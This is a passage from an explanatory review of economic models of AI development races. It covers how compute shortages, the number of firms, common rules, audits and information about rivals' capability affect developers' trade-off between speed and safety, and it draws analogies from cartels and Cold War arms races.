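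The effect on safety also depends on which firm gets a discount on compute. Suppose the leader is better at turning compute into performance, and each firm has its own separate chance of causing a disaster. If $\theta$ is low, giving the leader a discount is worse for safety than giving it to the laggard, because the wider gap pushes the laggard to cut corners. If $\theta$ is high enough, helping the leader is better, because it relieves the pressure on the firm most likely to win. A shortage that spares a leader with its own data centres creates a similar gap, but by raising the price of the laggard's chips rather than lowering the price of the leader's.

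Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computing the equilibrium for many combinations of values, and each claim held. They did not prove the claims in general, because the equations have no simple solution. They assumed that every firm knows its rivals' costs and that no firm can enter or leave the race.

### How the number of firms can reverse the effect

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises or lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom once it arrives, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

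Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI when the number of firms is below the critical number, but above it each expects to lose and races anyway. According to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because the firms can then do more safety work as well as capability work. By this reasoning, a shortage of resources would make a race between few firms slower but more dangerous.

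More compute brings AGI sooner because firms put at least some of it into speed. The change of sign is less obvious. This invented example is simpler than a real race, but it shows one way the sign can change.

Suppose the chance that a firm's AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its compute that the firm puts into speed. If the AGI is safe, the first firm to reach it gets 100 and the others get nothing. If it causes a disaster, every firm loses 50. A firm that put all its compute into speed would reach AGI at a rate of 40 percent a year, and firms discount future payoffs by 10 percent a year. A shortage then takes away three quarters of every firm's compute.

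| Number of firms | Average value of AGI's arrival to each firm before the shortage | Chance that AGI causes a disaster, before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7 | 28.3% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | −10.3 | 36.5% | 35.8% |

A firm that slows down may still win later. With two firms, that later payoff is worth waiting for. A compute shortage delays it, which makes waiting less attractive, so each firm takes more risk to win now. With eight firms, continuing the race leads on average to a loss, mostly because another firm is likely to cause a disaster. A shortage delays that loss, so the firms have less reason to rush to win first.

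In this example the critical number is four, and it drops to three if each firm would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. News of danger could therefore change whether a later shortage raises or lowers the risk. If three firms learned that they would each lose 150 in a disaster instead of 50, the critical number would fall from above three to below three, and scarcity would reduce the risk instead of increasing it.

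Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry. It depends on how much firms value winning and how much they fear a disaster, and their public statements are poor evidence of either.

### Why a firm might ask for a rule that binds it

In Tan's model above, competitors deploy AGI at an expected loss because they think a rival will deploy it anyway. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn get a similar result from crowding. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that since a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

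The eight-firm example shows how strong this pressure can be. Before the shortage, each firm puts 36.5 percent of its compute into speed and expects to lose 9.5 overall. If one firm cuts its share to 10 percent while the others keep theirs unchanged, its expected loss grows to 13.1. If it leaves, its expected loss is 16.6, because it still suffers from the others' disasters and can no longer win. But if all eight cut their shares to 10 percent, each expects to gain 4.8.

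So a firm can want a common rule purely for its own profit. Unlike a firm that hopes to raise its rivals' costs, it doesn't need the rule to hurt anyone else. Bueno de Mesquita argues that this may explain why some AI companies have called for stricter regulation while investing billions in development. But a company that expects no rule to pass can also call for one without giving anything up.

The economists suggest that a firm can help itself by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals should then slow down too. This also holds in the example, where the other firms have less reason to hurry when one firm is less likely to cause a disaster. Gan's model of racing AI developers gives some numbers for how much they slow down.

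### The contest and the shared hazard in numbers

Gan follows three identical developers through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research and keeps that share fixed. Another 5 percent goes to safety, and the rest is used to serve customers.

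The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda=\left(h+k\,\dot F\right)e^{-S}$$

where $h$ is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, $\dot F$ is how fast capability is rising, and $k$ is the danger of each step up. $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, which shrinks both dangers. Going slower lets developers reach each level with more knowledge, but it also means that they spend longer at each level. Delay reduces risk only if the benefit of knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

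If no disaster happens, each developer keeps its existing business, and one of them also wins a prize. Developer $n$'s chance of winning depends on when it finishes, at time $T_n$:

$$p_n=\frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}$$

The parameter $\kappa$ measures how decisive the contest is, and Gan sets it so that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Only differences in finishing dates affect these odds, so delaying every developer equally leaves them unchanged, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament.

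Two things push developers to go faster than they would choose to as a group. First, a developer that speeds up raises its odds of winning by lowering its rivals' odds, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this shift. Second, a developer bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, because a disaster would also destroy its rivals' stakes. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

Finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a developer's payoff, with 0.25 points coming from receiving the payoff sooner and 2.5 from better odds of winning. But the developer counts only a third of the danger, so it will accept a month's delay only if that cuts the industry's cumulative hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, the industry counts all the danger and no developer improves its odds by finishing sooner, so a month's delay is worth accepting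 if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

The table gives the outcomes. The share of compute is the share that goes into capability research.

| Arrangement | Share of compute | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Developers choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
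| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

In the last row, capability research nearly halts. It gets 0.06 percent of compute, so AI advances mainly because the developers' stock of compute doubles every six months, which multiplies it almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. A government would have to be very confident in such a rule to impose it for nearly six years. The 30-month rule, which still cuts the risk by 28 percentage points, is probably the fairer comparison.

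How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers take full account of the danger they create. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it second closes only another 39 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed.

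### One developer slows down alone

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent as large as the drop when the same restriction binds all three.

Milder restraint by one developer comes only slightly closer to matching a common rule. If one developer goes down to 10 percent, its two rivals go to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three go down to 10 percent.

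By Gan's formulas, the risk would have dropped to about 61 percent even if the two rivals had carried on at 50 percent, because one of three dangerous projects had nearly stopped. The rivals' response accounts for only the last four points of the fall to 57 percent. Their research would now finish after about 20 months instead of 18, while the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. That is a lot to give up for a two-month delay, although the developer would keep its existing business if everyone survived.

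When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with the business each developer keeps whoever wins, but they speed up if the prize is smaller. With three developers, the dividing line is a prize worth three times that business, which is exactly what Gan assumes. With four, it is eight times that business. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's advice that a firm should commit to caution to slow its rivals is therefore riskier than it sounds, especially in an industry with many developers.

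It also requires rivals to see the commitment and believe it. In Gan's calculation, rivals know the restrained developer's research share exactly. If they couldn't tell a real slowdown from a claimed one, they would have no reason to move from 50 percent, and the risk would stay at about 61 percent. Fudenberg and Koh make the related point that questions about what rivals can observe don't arise in an older type of race model, in which firms choose once and for all how much safety to give up for speed. They describe Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model as an extension of that type.

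Full openness would have a much larger effect. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each one's research would move all of them toward the same danger. In Gan's model, they would then choose the same pace as under the common rule, even without it. This is an ideal case. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

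### Audits that leave speed alone

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which AI companies accept safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from finishing early.

Audits could still lead developers to do more safety work. If audits raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, because safer development makes hurrying less dangerous. The chance of a catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, the same safety share would reduce that chance to 4.1 percent.

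Developers would also speed up if audits made safety research more productive. If each month of safety work produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would drop to 63 percent at the old pace but only to 66 percent at the faster one. In the cases Gan examines with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the drop in risk.

Gan's conclusion is correct about speed, but it understates the effect of audits in the model's results. A fall from 75 to 54 percent is larger than the fall when one developer almost stops its research, and developers would keep at least two thirds of the benefit of more productive safety work. It is doubtful whether the accord would produce anything like a fivefold increase in safety research. The model doesn't test this, because the increase is one of its assumptions and it doesn't represent how the audits work.

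In the race with a 25 percent safety share, developers put the other 75 percent of their compute into research, which leaves none to serve customers. Gan's developers accept this because their payoff leaves out the money that customers pay them. Real developers would be very reluctant to give up that revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how far they would speed up.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), puts a value on customers' compute. In its model, a regulator oversees a single developer and can take compute for safety from either customers or capability research, within a limit on how much service customers may lose. Taking it from customers cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a more optimistic scenario, without changing the pace of development. That is within one percentage point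 of the best tested rule that also slows research. The model has no rival that could speed up in response, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real race.

### What a chip shortage does in Gan's model

Gan's papers deal mainly with rules, but the equations of the racing model can also be applied to a compute shortage. In the model, the speed of progress depends on the amount of compute used for capability research, while safety learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, regardless of the total.

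If every developer lost half its compute, racing developers would take compute from customers to restore their old pace. They chose that pace because going slower wasn't worth the lost odds of winning, and a shortage doesn't change that. If they instead kept giving half of their remaining compute to research, the takeoff period would stretch from 18 to 22 months and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 66 percent.

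If developers lost a fifth of their compute, this would reduce customers' compute by 42 percent, and neither the pace nor the risk would change. If they lost half, they would put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research and finish in a little over 18 months. So in this model a shortage has almost no effect on safety, because developers cut customers' compute instead.

This is too extreme to be a forecast. Developers use revenue from customers to pay for chips, so one that stopped serving customers would soon be short of both revenue and chips.

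### Where the calibration breaks down

Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the contest's decisiveness so that racing developers would put 50 percent of their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for developers to race that fast, but not that competition would make them do so.

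No level of decisiveness works when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so extra time at each level adds more danger and delay becomes less valuable. With a nine-month period, a developer whose rivals put 50 percent into research would do better almost stopping or racing flat out than joining them at 50. If Gan keeps the original decisiveness instead of refitting it, all three developers race flat out.

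The calibration also fails if the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. The danger is then so small that developers would go beyond 50 percent even if speed didn't help them win. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the model needs a higher figure because it describes a world in which AI has already started to improve very fast. That is reasonable, but someone who accepts the surveyed figures even for that world can't use the model to blame the contest.

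The calibration works at a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, but the stakes are smaller. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and removing the contest as the first step closes 69 percent of the gap instead of 91 percent.

### The assumptions that decide the sign

The models disagree about scarcity largely because they treat safety research differently. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety research can shrink when compute does, so a shortage can do harm. In Gan's racing model, a developer that keeps 5 percent of its compute in safety learns just as fast after losing half its chips, and half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. In Gan's model, a shortage therefore can't deprive safety research of the compute it needs, though it may have other effects.

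There is little evidence on which treatment is closer to the truth. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They cite a 2022 study in which training a language model to be harmless scaled about as well with model size as training it to be helpful. That is some evidence that $\theta$ was low for chatbots that give offensive answers, but it is weak evidence about systems that could cause a catastrophe. If AI agents take over most safety research, safety will depend more on compute, which would raise $\alpha$ and therefore the value of $\theta$ above which a shortage helps.

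Models also disagree about how the number of firms affects risk. In Gan's calibration, where each new developer brings its own compute, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two developers to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn instead divide a fixed amount of resources among more firms and find that this too increases speed and risk. But in an earlier contest model by Polborn (2025), extra competitors make everyone less reckless, and the big increase in danger comes from adding a second competitor. All players in that model end up equally active, and only the most reckless one determines which levels of activity can last. A rule or shortage that restrained the careful players but not the most reckless one would therefore achieve little in that model.

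A severe shock may change how many firms remain in the race, so it matters whether they can leave. Leaving does not protect a firm from a disaster that would ruin everyone, which is why unprofitable firms stay in the eight-firm example. It can protect a firm if the harm falls mainly on the firm that caused it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that, in that case, competition can lead firms to release AI too early to gain an advantage, or too late because they hope to learn from a rival's experience. Releasing too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

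A shortage could also force firms out by making chips unaffordable. With the numbers in the invented example, a shortage that left all eight firms in the race would lower the chance of a disaster from 36.5 to 35.8 percent. If the same shortage drove out six of them, the chance would fall to 30.9 percent, with most of the drop coming from having fewer competitors.

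## Models of what a developer infers about rivals' losses and strength

### Guessing a rival's loss from one's own

Most of the models above assume that each firm knows how strong its rivals are. After a real shock, a developer knows its own loss but has to estimate its rivals' losses. Its own loss is useful evidence because the same event hit them too, but it can mislead the developer and its rivals at the same time.

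As an illustration, suppose firms A and B each start with 100 units of compute. Each firm's loss is the sum of a common part, $C$, which is the same for both, and a private part, $P$, which reflects its own contracts and luck. The common part and the two private parts are independent and normally distributed, with equal variances. Their means are zero, because a loss here means a departure from what the firm had planned for. A's best estimate of B's loss is then

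$$E[L_B\mid L_A]=\frac{\mathrm{var}(C)}{\mathrm{var}(C)+\mathrm{var}(P)}\,L_A$$

If the common and developer-specific parts of the loss have equal variances, the fraction is one half. If A loses 40 units, it attributes 20 to the common part and 20 to its own bad luck, so it expects B to have lost 20.

If B has also lost 40, each firm has 60 units left but thinks the other has 80. Each wrongly believes it has fallen 20 behind, and in the raffle contest each would put its chance of winning at 43 percent when it is actually 50. Each also underestimates how worried the other is. A thinks that B lost 20 and that B would therefore guess that A lost 10, so A expects B to feel only 10 behind.

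Both firms have reasoned soundly. B does lose 20 on average across all the cases in which A loses 40. But both firms tend to think they have fallen behind when the common part is unusually bad, and that they have pulled ahead when it is unusually mild.

The error disappears if the firms can see each other's resources, and most of it disappears if they learn only the size of the common loss. If both know that the common loss was 40, A concludes that it had no bad luck of its own and expects B to have lost 40 too. A still can't tell whether B was lucky or unlucky, but it no longer has a reason to think it has fallen behind.

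The figure of 20 units depends on the assumed variances. If the common part had three times the variance of each private part, A would expect B to have lost 30 units and would think it was only 10 behind. Real developers also know something about their rivals' suppliers, which would improve their guesses.

A mistaken belief about chips matters more if a firm that thinks it is behind can catch up by cutting safety.

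### Why knowing rivals' capability can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, $x$, and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. Its score is $x-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

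A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so when $\mu$ is large, capability usually contributes more to the score than cutting safety does.

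When developers can all see each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Its payoff is then about $s-\Delta$, compared with $(1-\eta)s$ if it lets the leader win. The runner-up therefore gains from overtaking only if $s$ is above $\Delta/\eta$, so the leader sets its safety to $\Delta/\eta$, or to 1 if $\Delta/\eta$ is greater than 1.

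With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance. A shock that narrows the lead can therefore be very dangerous even if it makes both teams less capable, while one that widens the lead makes the leader safer. If both teams lose the same amount of capability, the risk stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team is careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risks. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of $x/(1+\eta)$, up to a maximum of 1.

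Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know even their own capability. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Importance of capability ($\mu$) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

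Public knowledge of capabilities compares worst with private knowledge when capability is important. If capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the two teams are close, which is more likely than both being weak. When the importance of capability, $\mu$, doubles from 2 to 4, the risk falls to a quarter of its former level with private knowledge but only to about half with public knowledge.

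In the last row of the table, two mildly hostile teams are safer when they can see each other's capability. *Racing to the Precipice* describes this exception, but its abstract states too broadly that danger increases the more teams know about each other.

The safest case is the one where no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. It fits AI less well now than in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues argued that teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI was to build. Developers can now test their own models, so they know much more about their own capability than about their rivals'.

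A shared shock can also make privately informed teams less safe if each thinks the shock hit only itself. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, a $\mu$ of 2, and capabilities of 1.6 and 0.8. The leader's safety is 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A shock then lowers both capabilities by 0.4.

If both teams know that the loss was common, they revise their estimates of the whole field and the risk stays at 20 percent. But if each attributes the entire loss to its own bad luck, the leader reduces its safety from 0.8 to 0.6, and the risk doubles to 40 percent. If each guesses that half the loss was common, as in the example with 40 units, the risk is roughly 30 percent. When capabilities are public, the risk stays at 20 percent because both teams see that the gap is still 0.8.

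A public estimate of how much a shock has set back the whole field could reduce false alarms without revealing which developers are close in capability. Publishing each developer's capability would also correct the error behind those alarms, but it could start a race between two developers that turn out to be level.

### When luck also decides who wins

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Their competitors are states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the choice between safety and speed is the same. State 1's chance of winning is

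$$p_1=\frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1)+\exp(m k_2)}$$

where $k$ is capability minus safety and $m$ is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1 in $k$, a state wins 52 percent of the time if $m$ is 1, 73 percent if $m$ is 10 and 99 percent if $m$ is 50.

The equations have no simple general solution when capabilities are public, but it isn't hard to solve them for particular cases. With maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is:

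| Leader's lead in capability | $m=2$ | $m=4$ | $m=10$ | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 18% | 0% |

Whether narrowing the gap between rivals is dangerous depends on how much a small lead improves a developer's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 10, a shock that closes a gap of 1 raises the risk from 18 to 80 percent. At a decisiveness of 2, closing the same gap lowers the risk from 8 percent to zero, because luck matters so much that two equal rivals gain nothing by cutting corners, while a rival that knows it is behind still gains something.

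Emery-Xu and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the two states might have. In their main example, where $\mu$ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but to cut safety to win if they discover they are close.

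As decisiveness falls, two states that know they are close in capability soon gain little from cutting corners, so both become more careful. States that know only their own capability react more slowly, because weak ones still expect to be behind. Outcomes are always at least as safe when states don't know even their own capability as when each knows only its own.

For the same enmity and $\mu$, however, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49 percent chance of disaster with either private or public knowledge when the highest score always wins. The case against openness in this example is therefore strongest when decisiveness is high but luck still matters.

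Decisiveness may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and American spending rose steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive when scientists learned what extra effort would achieve. If AI develops the same way, openness would become riskier as the race nears its end.

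They also use the model to explain Cold War races. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that its rival was ahead but within reach. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as important, then gave the delayed American satellite project higher priority. The first American satellite was in orbit within four months.

Soviet missile claims were harder to check. Premier Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

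The missile race is a good example of a country wrongly believing that it had fallen behind. It is a weaker example of openness preventing a race, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one case for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public knowledge, so their cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

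In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's safety matters too, as it would if every developer ran dangerous systems during the race. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it chooses to be less cautious. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and both states' safety counts equally, each chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than in the basic model, unless safety was already at its maximum.

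In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, states decide when to deploy. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize this line of work as finding that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A shock that leaves one side far behind therefore doesn't reliably lower the risk, especially if the rivals are bitter enemies.

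### Laggards who don't know they are behind

In those models, capability is fixed and each competitor chooses its safety level once. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) instead models a two-stage contest between two competitors and leaves out safety. Each competitor continuously decides how hard to work, and only the first to complete both stages wins the final prize.

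Once one competitor finishes the first stage, the other has to decide whether to continue. Suppose each stage takes 12 months on average at full effort, which costs 1 a month, and money later is worth as much as money now. The leader continues if the prize is worth at least 12, which is its expected cost of finishing. A laggard that can see the leader's progress continues only if the prize is worth at least 36, because it has more work left and will probably lose.

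Now suppose the prize is worth 45 and a chip shortage raises everyone's costs by half. The leader's minimum rises to 18 and the laggard's to 54. The leader carries on, but the discouragement effect makes the laggard quit, even though the shock raised both developers' costs by the same proportion and did not change the leader's progress.

A competitor that doesn't know it is behind may keep going. Bimpikis and colleagues examine a case in which the second stage is shorter than the first and both competitors are sure that the project is possible. The prize is small enough that a competitor would quit if it could see that it was behind. When progress is hidden, both start at full effort and become more pessimistic over time, because the other has probably finished the first stage by then. They eventually cut their effort, but neither quits before one of them wins.

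Competitors settle at the level of effort that keeps their beliefs about each other steady. The more a rival works, the more likely it is to have secretly finished the first stage. But each month without a winner is evidence that it hasn't, since a rival in the second stage would probably finish soon. If the second stage takes half as long as the first and competitors cut back once they see a 30 percent chance that their rival is ahead, they continue at 60 percent of full effort.

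News of a rival's progress can encourage a laggard, rather than discourage it, when nobody knows whether the project is possible. The laggard learns that the first stage can be done, and may continue if the prize is large enough. A new training method that works for one AI developer might encourage its rivals in this way, even as it puts them further behind.

Bimpikis and colleagues study how an organizer can get an innovation quickly, and they find that it should often keep progress secret for a while before announcing it. Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan (2024), in *Dynamic Development Contests*, study an organizer with a limited budget and find that it should disclose each change in the competition with a probability that never falls over time. Someone who wanted to slow AI down would have the opposite goal. Once everyone believes a very advanced model is possible, showing laggards how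 far behind they are may lead some to stop, whereas secrecy keeps them working.

### Committing where rivals can see

A developer can also influence its rivals through what they see. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) models a contest in which one competitor commits to its effort before the other chooses. A favorite (the competitor more likely to win) commits to more effort than it would if both chose at once, and an underdog commits to less.

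The raffle contest shows why. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs the favorite 1 and the underdog 1.5.

| | Favorite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Profits (favorite, underdog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 24 | 16 | 40 | 36 and 16 |
| Favorite commits first | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 and 6.3 |
| Underdog commits first | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 and 16.7 |

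The favorite commits to more effort because the underdog responds by reducing its own, while the underdog commits to less because the favorite then feels less threatened and also reduces its effort. In this example, both earn more when the underdog goes first than when they choose at the same time. Under Dixit's result, then, whether visible commitment speeds up a race depends on who commits.

A shared shock can change which developers have a reason to commit early. Possajennikov (2008) proves in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* that committing early gains nothing in a contest between two equal competitors, but is beneficial with three or more. If a shortage hits two equal developers equally, neither gains by committing early. If it hits one harder, the other becomes the favorite and can gain by signing large chip contracts that its rival can see. A shock that makes the two equal again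 removes that advantage.

A commitment can influence a rival only if the rival sees the commitment itself rather than a claim about it. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, describes a result by Morgan and Várdy in which even a small cost of observing can eliminate the advantage of moving first. A rival that can already predict the first mover's choice has no reason to check it. The first mover then can't influence the rival by choosing differently, so both act as if they had chosen at the same time.

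Pelosse finds that the first mover's advantage can survive if the rival can buy more or less precise information and the first mover is unpredictable enough to make some checking worthwhile. Large data centres are fairly easy to see, so observation may be less of a problem for chips than for a promise to spend more on safety.

Dixit's prediction about favorites has some experimental support. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favorites who moved first spent more than the equilibrium amount, and that underdogs often chose their best response. Total spending was significantly higher than in the equilibrium without commitment.

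### Seeing chips and seeing capability

The example of the two firms that each lost 40 units concerns resources, as does Dixit's result when the visible effort is a purchase of chips. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. deal with capability, and Bimpikis et al. deal with progress through a project. Information about chips can't simply replace information about capability in these models.

A compute shock changes a developer's resources immediately but its capability only gradually. If a leader loses half its chips and a laggard loses none, the gap in compute narrows, but the leader still has the better model. A laggard that sees only the chips may conclude that the race is close and cut safety to win it, while one that sees only released models may notice nothing until the leader's next release is late.

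The capability models don't cover this period because they treat capability as fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this for states by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. The assumption is less suitable for AI developers, whose compute has been growing quickly. A model in which firms see each other's chips now and the resulting capability months later would fit a compute shortage better.

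### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A developer could try to infer a rival's choice, as well as its loss, from its own. If two firms face the same shock and reason alike, perhaps each can treat its own decision to slow down as evidence that the other is slowing down too. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) works out how alike they would have to be for this to matter. Suppose racing adds 10 to a firm's payoff whatever its rival does, and a rival's restraint adds 40. If the firm counts its choice as evidence, slowing down has the higher expected value when the rival's chance of matching a decision to race and its chance of matching a decision to slow down average more than 62.5 percent. Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) argues that perfectly rational people in identical positions must reach the same answer, so they should choose the one that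 is best if everyone chooses it. Hofstadter put a similar dilemma to 20 friends, and 14 of them defected. A defector's choice matched 68 percent of the others' and a cooperator's only 26 percent, for an average of 47 percent, so in this group a person's own choice was no better than chance as a guide to anyone else's. Developers may be even less alike, since a shared shock can leave one far ahead and the other desperate. Lewis rejects the argument even for perfectly matched players, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and the firm gets 10 more by racing whatever the rival has decided. This objection is decisive if a firm wants to know what its choice will cause, but it applies only where racing is better regardless of what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's case of moderate danger, a firm does better by pacing if its rival paces, so even someone who agrees with Lewis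 would have reason to pace given good evidence that the rival will hold back.

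## Models of mutual restraint when a shock can be mistaken for cheating

Two developers that would both rather hold back than race still need a reason not to speed up secretly. The usual reason is the threat that if either breaks their agreement, the other will race too. This works well if each can see what the other is doing. Otherwise, a developer that notices something suspicious has to guess whether its rival cheated or a shock produced the same signs. Economists first studied this problem in cartels, whose members also agree to hold back and can't rely on a court to enforce the agreement.

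### Price wars that nobody started

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members limit output to keep prices high. Each member can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that customers are buying less, or that another member is selling more than it agreed to.

If the members ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished. So they treat any price below a certain level as if somebody had cheated, and all of them compete hard for a while before returning to the agreement. This threat deters all of them from cheating, so every price war in the model starts because of weak demand. The members know this, but they still fight because the threat would otherwise stop working.

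Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, built a small version of this game for an experiment. In each round, two firms choose between low output (restraint) and high output (cheating). Demand is low in 20 percent of rounds, medium in 60 percent and high in 20 percent. When demand is medium, each firm earns 9 if both show restraint, but a restrained firm whose rival cheats earns only 2.5. When demand is low, each firm also earns 2.5 if both show restraint. A restrained firm that earns 2.5 therefore can't tell whether its rival cheated or demand was low.

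Suppose each round counts for three quarters as much as the one before, and any such bad result sets off a price war of three rounds of high output. A firm then expects to earn 40.9 in total if it shows restraint and 39.3 if it cheats whenever there is no price war. A two-round price war would be too short to deter cheating. Even though neither firm cheats, they spend 37.5 percent of their time in price wars. If they could see demand after each round, they would need no price wars and would each earn 48.4.

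When students played this version, both players showed restraint in 71 percent of rounds if they could work out afterwards what the other had done, and in 41 percent if they couldn't. The published article, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012), concludes, however, that knowing the next round's demand may help collusion more than seeing a rival's past choices, especially once players have experience.

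Evidence from real cartels is scarcer because most are illegal and secret. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from an American railroad cartel of the 1880s to test whether prices switched between collusion and price wars. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) reexamined the same cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's explanation.

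### What a rival's slow release means

The comparison with AI needs some care because a developer that breaks a pacing agreement goes faster, and its rivals may not see the result for months. They do see when it releases models and how good those models are.

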